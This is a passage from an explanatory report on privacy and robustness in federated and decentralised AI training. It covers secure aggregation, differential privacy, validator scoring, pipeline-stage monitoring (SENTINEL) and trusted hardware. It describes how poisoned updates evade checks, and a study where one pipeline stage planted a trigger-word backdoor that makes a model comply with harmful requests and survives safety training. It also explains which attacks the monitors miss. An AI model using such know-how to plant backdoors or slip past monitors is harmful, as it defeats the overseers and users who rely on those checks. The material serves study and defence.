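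This repair creates a loophole. If C was only slow, its message of 996 may arrive after the aggregator has worked out its masks. The aggregator could then calculate 996 + 2 + 6 = 1,004, which wraps around to 4, C's update. To prevent this, each hospital adds a second mask that it chooses alone and also splits into shares. The aggregator may ask for the shares that remove C's pairwise masks if C dropped out, or for those that remove its second mask if it did not, but honest hospitals never supply both.

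The right threshold t depends on how much the hospitals trust the aggregator. Bonawitz and colleagues (2016) set t at more than half of the participants if the aggregator follows the protocol. The threshold rises to two-thirds if the aggregator may lie about who has dropped out, and to four-fifths if it can also read the memory of some participants. With a four-fifths threshold, a group of five could lose at most one member per round. All three cases assume that the participants follow the protocol.

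An aggregator might also invent participants. If it invented four of the five hospitals in a round, it could subtract their updates from the sum and read the real hospital's update. The 2017 paper's protocol prevents this by having participants register their keys in a public directory and sign their messages. That is easy for five known hospitals but much harder for millions of phones. Each participant's overhead also grows in proportion to the size of the group. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents protocols whose overhead grows far more slowly, though this makes little difference with five hospitals.

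Registration does not stop real participants from colluding, as Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*. In the example, A and B can still find C's update by subtracting their own from the total: 12 − 3 − 5 = 4.

### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation does not protect against an attack that needs only the sum of the participants' updates. The November 2026 attack by Shrikanth and colleagues uses the published average and the attacker's own update, which any participant acting as the attacker would already have.

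The aggregator can exploit the sum too. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) considers a curious server that trains an image classifier with several participants. If each participant takes exactly one plain training step, the server can calculate their pooled gradient from the average alone and try to reconstruct images from that gradient. The privacy experiments used this setting, which is the easiest for an attacker.

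Secure aggregation does remove the link between the data and their source. In the 2017 paper's example, a server can learn that somebody in the group typed a certain word, but not who. This protects a phone user among thousands of others much better than it protects one hospital among five, especially if a recovered note mentions a town.

### Differential privacy

To protect against attacks on the sum, the hospitals have to change the sum itself. Differential privacy does this by adding enough random noise that no single record can make much difference to the result. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a training run, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

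P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ allows for rare results that break the limit, so it should be very small, such as one in 100,000.

If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so a result that had a 10% chance without Mrs Smith's X-ray can have at most a 27.2% chance with it (plus δ). Suppose an attacker knows every other record and thinks there is a 50% chance that her X-ray was in the data. If δ is zero, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most 73%. The table gives the limits for other values of ε.

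| ε | Largest change in a result's probability | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.995% |
| 26.4 | 290 billion times | Almost 100% |

These limits also apply to attacks not yet invented, which is the main advantage of differential privacy over masking parts of a gradient. However, they do not hide facts about groups. If the model learns that miners near hospital E often have lung disease, someone could use this against a miner whose X-ray was never in the data.

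Training with differential privacy takes three steps. The hospital first clips each record's gradient to a maximum length C, so that no record can have an unlimited effect. It averages the clipped gradients, then adds random noise from a normal distribution to every weight's value. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, give the standard deviation of this noise for a participant that uses all m of its records in each of T rounds:

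σ = 2 × C × √(2 × T × ln(1/δ)) / (m × ε)

With C = 1, 100 rounds, 1,000 records, ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, σ is about 0.096. Noise of this size would hardly affect a model with one weight, but it is added to every weight, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. For 16,777,216 weights, as in one of the language-model experiments described earlier, that length is about 393, while the hospital's true gradient has a length of at most 1. A million records per hospital would reduce the noise's length to about 0.39. The hospitals could also train fewer weights or accept a larger ε.

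The amount of noise also depends on who adds it. If the hospitals trust the aggregator, it can add noise once, to the average. If they do not, each hospital has to add enough noise to protect itself. This is called local differential privacy, and it makes the average noisier. As a compromise, each of the five hospitals can add a fifth of the required variance and use secure aggregation so that the aggregator sees only the total. However, as *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) points out, this relies on honest participants. If four hospitals left out their noise, the standard deviation of the total noise would be only 45% of what was intended, and the remaining hospital's ε would more than double.

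### Protecting a record, a hospital or the fact of taking part

The meaning of ε depends on what the guarantee covers, and in the calculation above it covers a single record. A patient with ten X-rays in the data has ten times the ε, and a hospital with 1,000 records has an ε of 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection. Kotevska and colleagues give this as a reason an institution cannot rely on guarantees designed for individuals.

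Participant-level privacy instead treats the hospital's whole dataset as the thing that may change. The clipping limit then applies to the entire update, and more records no longer reduce the noise. In the example above, σ would rise from 0.096 to 96. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, argue that a specialised hospital may need this protection because its records resemble one another, so noise that hides each record can still leave the hospital's overall pattern visible.

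Even participant-level privacy covers only what its formal guarantee includes, usually the published models. Kotevska and colleagues consider a hospital that wants to hide whether it took part in training during a certain period. A hospital might want this if its participation would reveal an unannounced research programme. An observer could work out whether it took part from the public list of members and the timing of each round, even if every technical protection worked correctly. Kotevska and colleagues propose a version of differential privacy that covers everything an observer sees, including timing, but none of the arrangements in their worked example meets it.

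### Why private updates are hard to check

Robust aggregation rules such as the median compare individual updates. If the updates are 3, 5 and 400, the median is 5, but an aggregator that knows only their total, 408, cannot calculate it. *SAFELearning* (2021) states that because secure aggregation conceals the participants' models, an attacker can submit any parameters. The masks also hide false record counts. If E claimed 6,000 records instead of 1,000, the aggregator would see only a total of 10,000.

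If each hospital adds its own noise, differential privacy leaves the individual updates visible, but the noise makes malicious ones hard to detect. In the earlier example, honest gradients have a length of at most 1 and the noise has a length of 393. An intruder at E could send a malicious update of length 50 and add slightly less noise than the others. E's message would then have the usual length and be about as far from the other messages as they are from one another.

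However, the noise does not overwhelm the attack, because it is spread over nearly 17 million directions and adds only about 0.04 to the average in any one of them. The malicious update moves the average by 10 in a single direction. The four honest hospitals together could move it by at most 0.8, even if their updates all pointed the same way.

### How much the conflict costs

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved a limit on how well any method can do if the aggregator is curious and some participants are Byzantine. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at least

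d / (ε² × n × m²) + (f / n) × 1 / (ε² × m²) + (f / n) × G²

Here d is the number of weights, n the number of participants, m the number of records each holds and f the number of Byzantine participants. As before, G measures how much the honest participants' gradients disagree, and the error is the extra loss compared with the best possible model. Privacy alone adds the first term, robustness alone adds the third, and the second appears only when the hospitals want both. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) finds a similar three-part division for a different algorithm.

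If every hospital had ten times as many records, the first two terms would be 100 times smaller, but the third would stay the same.

The second term is smaller than the first as long as the model has more weights than there are attackers, which is practically always true. So, in principle, making a private system robust adds little error beyond what robustness usually adds. This requires a good aggregation rule, though. With the median, the second term in the guarantee is multiplied by d, so the error from noise can grow in proportion to the number of attackers.

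The rule that Allouah and colleagues propose considers every way of leaving out f participants. It finds the direction in which each remaining group's updates differ most, then averages the updates of the group for which this difference is smallest. With one attacker among five hospitals, there are five groups to compare, but with ten attackers among 100 participants there are about 17 trillion.

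A condition in the proof also limits its direct relevance. For five hospitals with 1,000 records each, the proof covers only values of ε up to about 0.03, a much stricter privacy setting than most practical systems use. According to the paper, a slightly weaker limit holds without this condition.

Boudou and colleagues found an apparent exception to the conflict when they studied generalisation error, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. When there are attackers and privacy is weak, adding noise widens this gap. Once there is enough noise that attackers can no longer tell whether a particular record was in the data, adding more narrows it. But a model that has learned nothing also has no gap, because it does equally badly on both. The result does not remove the harm shown in the 2023 proof, which concerns how well the model fits its training data.

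### Noise that cancels and aggregators that add it

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) eases this conflict by changing whom the hospitals have to trust. Its method, CAFCOR, uses noise that partly cancels. Each pair of hospitals shares a secret seed, as in secure aggregation, and one adds the resulting noise while the other subtracts it. Each hospital also adds a little noise of its own. Unlike a mask, this noise is limited in size, so the aggregator can still roughly compare the updates. The aggregator gradually reduces the weight of the updates that contribute most to the largest disagreement. This avoids comparing trillions of groups, so the method is practical with many participants.

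Xiang and colleagues assume that the aggregator is honest and keeps the updates to itself, so only the other hospitals and outsiders might try to infer private data. The aggregator takes the trimmed mean of the updates before adding noise, so it never has to sort noisy updates. It also blends each new update with the previous round's published result. This reduces how much one hospital can change the result in a round, so the aggregator can add less noise.

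Both methods protect a hospital's whole contribution. The table compares the error from their noise at ε = 1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The constants differ between the proofs, so the columns show how the error grows, not its actual size.

| Method | Error from noise | 5 participants, 1 attacker | 100 participants, 5 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each participant adds independent noise | d / n | 0.2 × d | 0.01 × d |
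| Noise that partly cancels (2025) | (f + 1) × d / n² | 0.08 × d | 0.0006 × d |
| Trusted aggregator adds noise (2026) | (1 + f / n) × d / n² | 0.048 × d | 0.0001 × d |

The gains are large for 100 participants but modest for five. Under the 2026 method, protecting against attackers also requires more noise, because one honest hospital can move a trimmed mean further than it can move an ordinary average. By Xiang and colleagues' formula, allowing for one attacker among five participants takes about 1.8 times as much noise as an ordinary average, and allowing for two takes 6.4 times as much.

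The experiments are less reassuring than the proofs. In the 2025 tests, 100 simulated participants, five of them malicious, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. CAFCOR reached 83% accuracy, the same as training with a trusted server and no attackers. Accuracy fell by 8 percentage points if the malicious participants shared their secrets with the server. Ordinary training with independent local noise reached only about 30%. But ε was between 26 and 28, and in a similar test on pictures of clothing it was almost 40. As the earlier table shows, an ε of 26.4 allows a result to become 290 billion times as likely, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection.

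Xiang and colleagues ran a larger simulation on the same two datasets, with 1,000 participants, 250 of them malicious. Each participant held only two of the ten types of image, so outliers were common even among honest participants. With noise, the trimmed mean was consistently the most accurate method under attack. Of the four robust rules they tried in their own framework, only the trimmed mean and a form of clipping gave useful accuracy. Neither paper tested a medical model or a group as small as five.

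### Checking an update without seeing it

Another approach uses cryptography to check updates while keeping them hidden. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true without disclosing the secret. Hospital C would send a sealed version of its update that it could not change later, with a proof that the number inside lies between 0 and 10. It could not produce a valid proof if the number were 400. As Allen and colleagues explain, checking a proof that a computation was correct usually takes far less work than repeating the computation. Most of the work lies in producing the proof, which C would have to do for millions of weights in every round.

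Like clipping, this kind of proof limits the size of an update. C could still send 10 instead of 4, and a backdoored update within the limit would pass. The proof also does not show whether C's records are real. Allouah and colleagues write that an earlier system combining zero-knowledge proofs with secure aggregation is computationally intensive, and that its designers did not work out how much accuracy it lost.

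Several servers can also share the work, using secure multi-party computation. Hospital C could split its update of 4 into 731 and 273, which add up to 4 modulo 1,000, and send one part to each of two servers. Neither part alone reveals anything about the update. Each server adds up the parts it receives from all the hospitals, and adding the two totals modulo 1,000 gives the sum of the updates. The hospitals have to trust the servers' operators not to combine the parts, which is more plausible if the operators are independent organisations.

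Adding hidden numbers this way takes little computation, but finding out which of two hidden numbers is larger takes much more and requires the servers to exchange messages. Finding the median of five numbers takes at least six comparisons, so taking the median of five updates for each weight in a model with 16,777,216 weights would need about 100 million hidden comparisons per round. Allouah and colleagues say such methods are of limited practical use for robust aggregation because they have this difficulty with medians and nearest neighbours.

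A compromise with lower overhead is to reveal sums for small groups of participants and look for a group whose sum stands out. *DSFL* (2025) combines group-based secure aggregation with two servers. For the five hospitals, groups of two and three would narrow the search for the source of a poisoned update but weaken privacy. In the group of two, each hospital could work out the other's update.

Homomorphic encryption has similar strengths and weaknesses. It lets the aggregator add encrypted updates without decrypting them, and only someone with the secret key can read the total. The hospitals must keep this key from the aggregator, for example by splitting it among themselves so that several must cooperate to decrypt anything. In 2016, Bonawitz and colleagues rejected schemes based on Paillier encryption, an older system of this kind, as needing a great deal of computation. Newer homomorphic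 schemes compute averages efficiently, but Xiang and colleagues still describe the overhead as prohibitive when these schemes are combined with robust aggregation rules.

None of these checks on participants stops a dishonest aggregator from changing the model after it has calculated the sum. The hospitals would need a further protocol, such as ELSA, to prevent this.

### What organisations already use

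The simplest forms of these defences are in everyday use. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) notes that Google, Apple and Microsoft have used local differential privacy to collect usage statistics. This is much easier than training a large model, because the companies estimate a few figures, such as how often people use an emoji, from a very large number of users. Zhu and colleagues describe secure aggregation as widely adopted. However, the performance figures in the 2017 paper come from a prototype and do not show how the protocol handles malicious updates.

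Hospitals can also get these tools without developing them. *DISCO* (Vignoud, Rousset and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source platform that trains models in a web browser and that a network of hospitals could install privately. The platform offers clipping and Gaussian noise, and participants who train without a central aggregator can split their updates into secret shares. Byzantine-robust aggregation was still under development when the paper appeared, so a group using the platform then could hide its updates but had no built-in defence against a poisoned one.

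The evidence for systems that are both private and robust comes from simulations on small image datasets. Researchers also tested the attacks on sums under controlled conditions, using public data and training settings they chose. *Federated Learning Security*, by Martinez del Rincon and Alouani, describes a project at Queen's University Belfast to compare attacks and defences under more realistic conditions, including malicious updates that resemble honest ones. The project focuses on networks of many small devices, so its results may not apply directly to a handful of hospitals.

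## Checking training done by strangers over the internet

The five hospitals know one another, but the model they downloaded at the start may come from a training run whose participants were strangers. The organiser of such a run has to check whether each participant did its assigned work and whether it secretly added anything else.

### How internet links became fast enough

In a data centre, processors normally exchange gradients after every training step. For a model with 72 billion weights, the gradients take up 288 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Sending them over a 500-megabit-per-second connection would take 77 minutes, while a step in a data centre can take less than a second.

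Participants can get around this by exchanging updates less often and compressing them heavily. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest run of this kind up to March 2026, which trained a language model of that size on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each round went as follows:

1. As in federated averaging, every participant started from the same weights and trained on its own share of the text, here for 30 steps.
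2. It added to its update whatever it had left unsent in earlier rounds, multiplied by 0.95.
3. It divided the total into blocks of 4,096 values, kept the 64 largest in each block and rounded them to 2 bits.
4. It uploaded those values and saved the remainder for the next round.
5. It downloaded the other participants' compressed updates, averaged them all and applied the average to its weights.

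Because the participant saves the remainder, it eventually sends small but persistent changes. If a weight's update is 0.3 and does not make the top 64, the participant keeps it. If the next update is 0.4, the participant uses 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.685 for that weight when choosing the next top 64.

Each value needs 2 bits plus 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072. This 146-fold reduction shrinks an update from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Participants trained for 20 minutes in each round and spent 70 seconds communicating, so their processors were busy about 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model of 10 billion weights, each exchange took about 8.3 minutes after 38 minutes of training.

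These were probably not household connections, though. With 20 participants, each had to download about 37 gigabytes per round, which requires more than 4 gigabits per second to finish in 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 500 megabits per second, at which the download would take ten minutes. The figures would roughly agree if the limit were 500 megabytes per second.

### What the open run achieved

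Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors could help train Covenant-72B without approval. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 per round and a maximum of 20. The organisers of INTELLECT-1 and of another internet run, Psyche Consilience, admitted only participants they had approved. The table compares these models with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

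| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 80.4 |
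| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023, after training on roughly half as much text. The two models also differed in their data and training recipes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, estimates that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for the leading models of the time.

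The result shows that an open run can produce a working model. It is weaker evidence about security, because nobody knows whether any participant seriously tried to corrupt the run.

### How the validator scores a contribution

Covenant-72B relied on a scheme called Gauntlet, in which a validator scores the updates and decides which ones count. The validator first runs quick checks on every participant, such as whether it is online and working from the current model. For a sample of participants, it then measures the loss on small batches of text before and after applying the update:

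score = loss before − loss after

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.490, the score is 0.010. Random numbers would probably raise the loss and get a negative score.

A participant could still copy somebody else's update, which would lower the loss just as well. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each participant a portion of the text, though portions may overlap, and the validator compares how much an update lowers the loss on that portion and on other text. Suppose A's update lowers the loss by 0.010 on A's text and by 0.007 elsewhere. If B submits a copy, the validator tests it on B's text, where it should do no better than on any other text A did not use. An update that lowers the loss more on random text than on the assigned text gets a negative score.

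On a small batch, either comparison could give the wrong result by chance. The validator therefore keeps a ranking across rounds using OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A participant who does slightly worse in most comparisons gradually falls in the ranking. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, so about seven were left out.

Finally, Gauntlet scales updates relative to their median length. If five updates had lengths of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 20, the last would shrink to about 1.1. This works much like norm clipping, except that the limit depends on the lengths of the submitted updates.

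Scoring an update by its effect is fairer to unusual participants than robust averaging, which penalises them for differing from the rest. But the validator needs samples of the text each participant trained on. These are easy to get when the organiser hands out public web pages. The hospitals could not use this method, because a validator would need E's patient records to judge E's update properly.

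### What the score misses

A backdoor can leave the measured loss no worse, because the validator's text is very unlikely to contain the trigger. An attacker could therefore do the assigned training honestly, add a small backdoor and still earn a good score. Lidin and colleagues do not report any test with a planted backdoor. Averaging and scaling would weaken one attacker's contribution, but the attacker could add the backdoor again in each of the run's thousands of rounds.

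Average loss can also hide damage to rare subjects. If one test passage in 10,000 concerned a particular lung disease, and an update raised the loss on that passage by 1.0, the average would rise by only 0.0001. An ordinary improvement of 0.010 on everything else would outweigh that rise.

The validator has less power than the aggregator in the hospitals' system. Participants download the selected updates and calculate the average themselves, so the validator cannot secretly change the joint model, but it could favour accomplices or exclude honest participants. Other participants can see the updates and could in principle rescore them, but the paper does not describe anyone doing so. Users of the chat version must also trust Covenant AI, the company that organised the run, because it did the final fine-tuning separately.

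### A backdoor from one stage of the model

Few people own eight data-centre processors. Organisers can use smaller machines through pipeline parallelism, which splits the model into stages of several consecutive layers and assigns each stage to a different participant. Participants pass activations forwards to the next stage and gradients back to the previous one. A participant running a middle stage never sees the text or the model's answers, and controls only a fraction of the weights.

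Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (April 2026) that this can be enough. They divided a small version of Meta's Llama model, with about 1 billion weights, into four stages and gave the attacker the second. The other participants were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance.

Before the joint training, the attacker took a copy of the public starting model and trained only the layers it would later control, so that the model would comply with harmful requests that ended with a trigger word. During the joint training, it added the resulting change to its stage in small portions. The other stages worked correctly.

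With the trigger, the share of aligned responses fell from 80% to 6%. The share started at only 80% because ordinary fine-tuning had already weakened the model's safeguards, and a model trained without any attack also answered 20% of the harmful requests. Ersoy and colleagues then gave the backdoored model further safety training, and the attack still succeeded on about 60% of prompts. When they added the whole change at once at the start, safety training removed it.

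The loss on held-out finance text hardly changed, so a score like Gauntlet's would probably have missed the attack. But the experiment covered only one small model and one subject, and the attacker knew in advance which layers it would get. Each stage was also held by only one participant, whereas in larger systems several participants hold copies of the same stage and average their weights, which would presumably dilute the backdoor.

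### Monitoring the signals between stages

SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, introduced in March 2026, places trusted machines called verifiers between the stages. All activations and gradients pass through them. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations it has seen:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × mean of the latest activations

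It does the same for gradients, with slightly different proportions. Whenever a worker sends something, the verifier measures how far it lies from the running average, using four measures of distance. It flags the worker if

|distance − median| ≥ k × (q₃ − q₁)

for any of the measures. The median and the quartiles q₁ and q₃ come from recent honest behaviour, and k starts at 1.5 and adjusts to keep false alarms rare. If the median is 1.0 and the quartiles are 0.9 and 1.1, a distance of 1.3 or more raises a flag. Five flags lead to a ban, although a worker can work them off with 100 clean steps, and extreme deviations lead to an immediate ban.

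Wrong numbers from an early stage also make honest workers at later stages produce odd results. When a verifier flags a worker, it therefore alerts the verifiers at later stages not to flag their workers for those results.

In the main tests, 128 workers trained a model with 600 million weights, and a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. The table shows some of the results; a lower final loss is better.

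| Attack | Attackers caught | Final loss without SENTINEL | Final loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced with zeros | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Gradients replaced with normal-looking noise | 79% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
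| Signs of 1% of gradient values flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection have a limited effect, and they prove that the final error is proportional to the detection threshold. But the effect is not always negligible. In the last row, the loss rises from 3.82 to 3.99, which raises perplexity by almost 19%.

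SENTINEL performed less consistently in larger tests. With a model of 1.2 billion weights, it missed every worker that added random noise to its activations. When attackers sent old activations instead, almost two-thirds of the workers it identified as malicious were honest. With 4 billion weights and 176 workers, it missed 31% of the attackers, but the final loss was only 0.05 higher than in a run without attacks.

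The method needs little computing power, and verifiers can run without graphics processors, but it relies on many assumptions. Someone trustworthy must run the verifiers and the first and last stages. All workers must be honest during the warm-up, which lasted for the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps in the main tests. False alarms rise sharply if more than 60% of the attackers act together.

More than half of the workers at every stage must also be honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues calculate how many malicious workers, b, a system can admit if it assigns everyone to stages at random:

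b ≤ d × p / 2 − p × √((d / 2) × ln(p / ε))

Here p is the number of stages, d is the number of workers at each stage, and ε is the accepted risk that attackers make up half or more of some stage. With 16 stages of 16 workers and a risk of 5%, the limit is 19 attackers among 256 workers. With eight workers per stage, as in the main tests, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The real risk may be lower than the formula implies, but an organiser would still want many workers at each stage.

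It is unclear whether SENTINEL would catch the backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues built. Nearly all its tests involve attackers who try to disrupt training. One of these attackers knew how the check worked and gradually pushed its signals in a chosen direction, and SENTINEL caught it every time. But a backdoor can work while changing very little on ordinary text, and the running average adapts to slow changes. The proof about the final error does not help either, because it concerns only the loss.

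### Repeating the work, screening the software and proving the training

The simplest check is to give the same work to two participants and compare their answers. This reveals cheating unless both cheat in the same way, but it uses half of the computing power. Checking a random sample takes less computing power but is easier to evade. If the organiser repeats 5% of the steps, someone who cheats in ten steps has a 60% chance of escaping (0.95¹⁰), and Dolatabadi and colleagues found that some attacks do their damage within a few steps. Honest answers can differ slightly because of rounding, so the comparison must allow for small differences.

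An organiser can also try to keep cheats out. Pluralis Research, which developed SENTINEL, took this approach in a run it described in July 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, spent 40 days training Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights in seven stages, on 500 billion tokens. For the same computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a data-centre baseline.

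A central service called the Authorizer decides which machines may join. It can check that a machine is fast enough, that others can reach it, that its owner has authenticated, and that it is running an unmodified copy of the official program. The Authorizer then signs a credential that soon expires. Participants check one another's credentials directly, so training does not have to wait for the Authorizer. The operator expels a participant by not renewing its credential.

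These checks add almost no overhead to training, but they cannot show that a machine's answers are correct. Unless the hardware attests to what is running, a machine's owner may be able to alter the program after admission or imitate an unmodified copy's responses. Someone the operator has barred might also return under another name.

Pluralis therefore kept the most sensitive work on its own machines, which ran the first and last stages and did all the averaging. Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless but acknowledge that it was not decentralised. They also write that no single party ever has the full weights, which is true of outside contributors, who each see one stage. But Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved copies of the weights, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model.

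Third, participants can prove that they trained as they said. In a scheme called proof-of-learning, the participant saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks whether it gets roughly the same weights. This takes less work than full duplication, but the check may come too late to prevent damage, and an attacker can hide small deviations within the tolerance allowed for rounding.

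*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such proofs as needing further research and development, meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototypes. Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the data and weights hidden from the verifier, but they take far too much computation for large training runs. Even a perfect proof would not show that the data had not been poisoned, just as a valid signature on a dataset does not.

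### Who could stop such a run

Supporters of open training want more people to have a say in AI. At present only organisations that can build or rent huge data centres can train the most capable models. Clark writes that distributed training, if it catches up, could shift the frontier from a few laboratories and cloud companies to "a larger federated collective". Avraham and colleagues want contributors to share in the value of the model they train, so they want to prevent anyone from taking the weights.

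The same change would make training harder to supervise. Proposals to regulate AI through computing power work only if large training runs are visible and somebody can refuse access to the chips. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training inside a cooperative cloud provider with 95% accuracy, but is less accurate when training is spread over several providers. A customer refused by one provider can divide the work among others. Some governments have considered limiting the speed of connections between chips, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster without permission. Methods like the one behind Covenant-72B would make such limits less effective, because they need so little communication.

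This concern is mostly about the future. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times as many. Still, the largest of Ansari's examples had only 10 billion weights, and Covenant-72B is about seven times larger.

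These runs could also have been stopped. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged all their updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare, and the run's validator worked through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing computing power. Pluralis could have ended its run by switching off the first stage.

Events soon after the Covenant-72B paper suggest that control may be more concentrated than the technology implies. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the network and had suspended payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves responded without addressing the allegations. Dare said that the company would continue its work on decentralised training elsewhere. If Dare's allegations are accurate, one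 person could cut off the money that attracted participants, although this would not mean that a public authority could halt a dangerous run.

Stopping a run does not withdraw the model either. Covenant AI published intermediate and final versions under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, so people with enough processors could resume training from any version. If the hospitals had built on one and later found a backdoor, they would have trouble finding out who was responsible, because the run's records identify participants by blockchain accounts, which can change hands.

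Avraham and colleagues ultimately want a protocol that works without central coordination. But the Authorizer, the trusted verifiers and the operator's own stages currently protect these systems from malicious participants, and they also give somebody the power to stop a run. Removing them would take away that protection and that power, and none of these papers shows how strangers could otherwise check one another's work.

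## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

A cloud company can normally read all the X-rays and notes a hospital sends it, and split inference does little to prevent this. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts a computation so that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter it. Through remote attestation, the hardware can also sign a statement identifying the software it is running, which the hospital can check to confirm that the protection is on before sending any data.

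Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the arrangement separates three roles. The cloud company runs the chip, the chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

### How a patient's record reaches a protected machine

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe a system that protects both the main processor and the graphics processor that runs the model. If hospital B were the customer, it would work roughly as follows:

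1. B writes a policy listing the software it accepts, with a hash for each item. It gives the policy to a key service, along with the key that decrypts its data.
2. The cloud company starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical machine with others. It uses a protected mode, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the company's own software never has.
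3. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of its first layer of software, and each layer then does the same for the next. These hashes are called measurements.
4. The virtual machine sends the graphics processor a random number. The graphics processor returns a signed report containing that number, which shows that the report is new, and measurements of its own software. The virtual machine checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificates and the measurements against values that NVIDIA publishes.
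5. The virtual machine and the graphics processor agree on a secret key and encrypt everything that passes between them.
6. The virtual machine obtains a signed copy of its own measurements and sends it to the key service with the graphics processor's report.
7. The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with B's policy. If the policy expects a hash beginning with 7f3a and the report contains 91c2, the service refuses. If everything matches, it releases the key, and the virtual machine can decrypt B's X-ray and note.

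On Intel machines, the signature in step 6 depends on a chain of keys. Intel certifies a provisioning key for each machine, the provisioning key certifies an attestation key, and the attestation key signs the measurements. Anyone who obtained a provisioning key could therefore certify their own attestation key and use it to sign false measurements.

Attesting both processors took 1.16 seconds on average. B would need to do this when the virtual machine starts, not for every X-ray. A complete check over the internet would take longer, because the tests ran every service on one machine and skipped some checks. Those checks were skipped because the processor was a pre-production model and the checking software did not recognise all of the graphics processor's measurements.

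Trusted hardware also makes it possible to check updates while keeping them hidden. If the hospitals' aggregator ran in a protected virtual machine, it could take the median of the individual updates without letting its operator read them. The hospitals could also confirm that it was running the agreed rule. But this approach relies on hardware to protect the updates, whereas secure aggregation relies on cryptography, so one compromised machine could expose every update.

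### Whom the hospital still has to trust

The hospital has to trust the chip makers to design the protection correctly and keep their signing keys safe. With an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor, it has to trust two American companies.

B must also trust whoever wrote the software inside the virtual machine. A measurement is a hash, so it does not show that a program is harmless. If the program saved a copy of every prompt in a file that the cloud company could read, its hash would still match the policy. B could ask an expert to read the source code, but this only helps if someone can rebuild the program exactly from that code and confirm that it matches the measurement.

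An administrator may also be able to get into a protected virtual machine. Many cloud companies manage their customers' programs with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside the machine and act there with full privileges. Their system therefore measures the AI application separately, releases the key only to that application, and disables the functions that copy its memory. These protections had no measurable effect on the model's speed.

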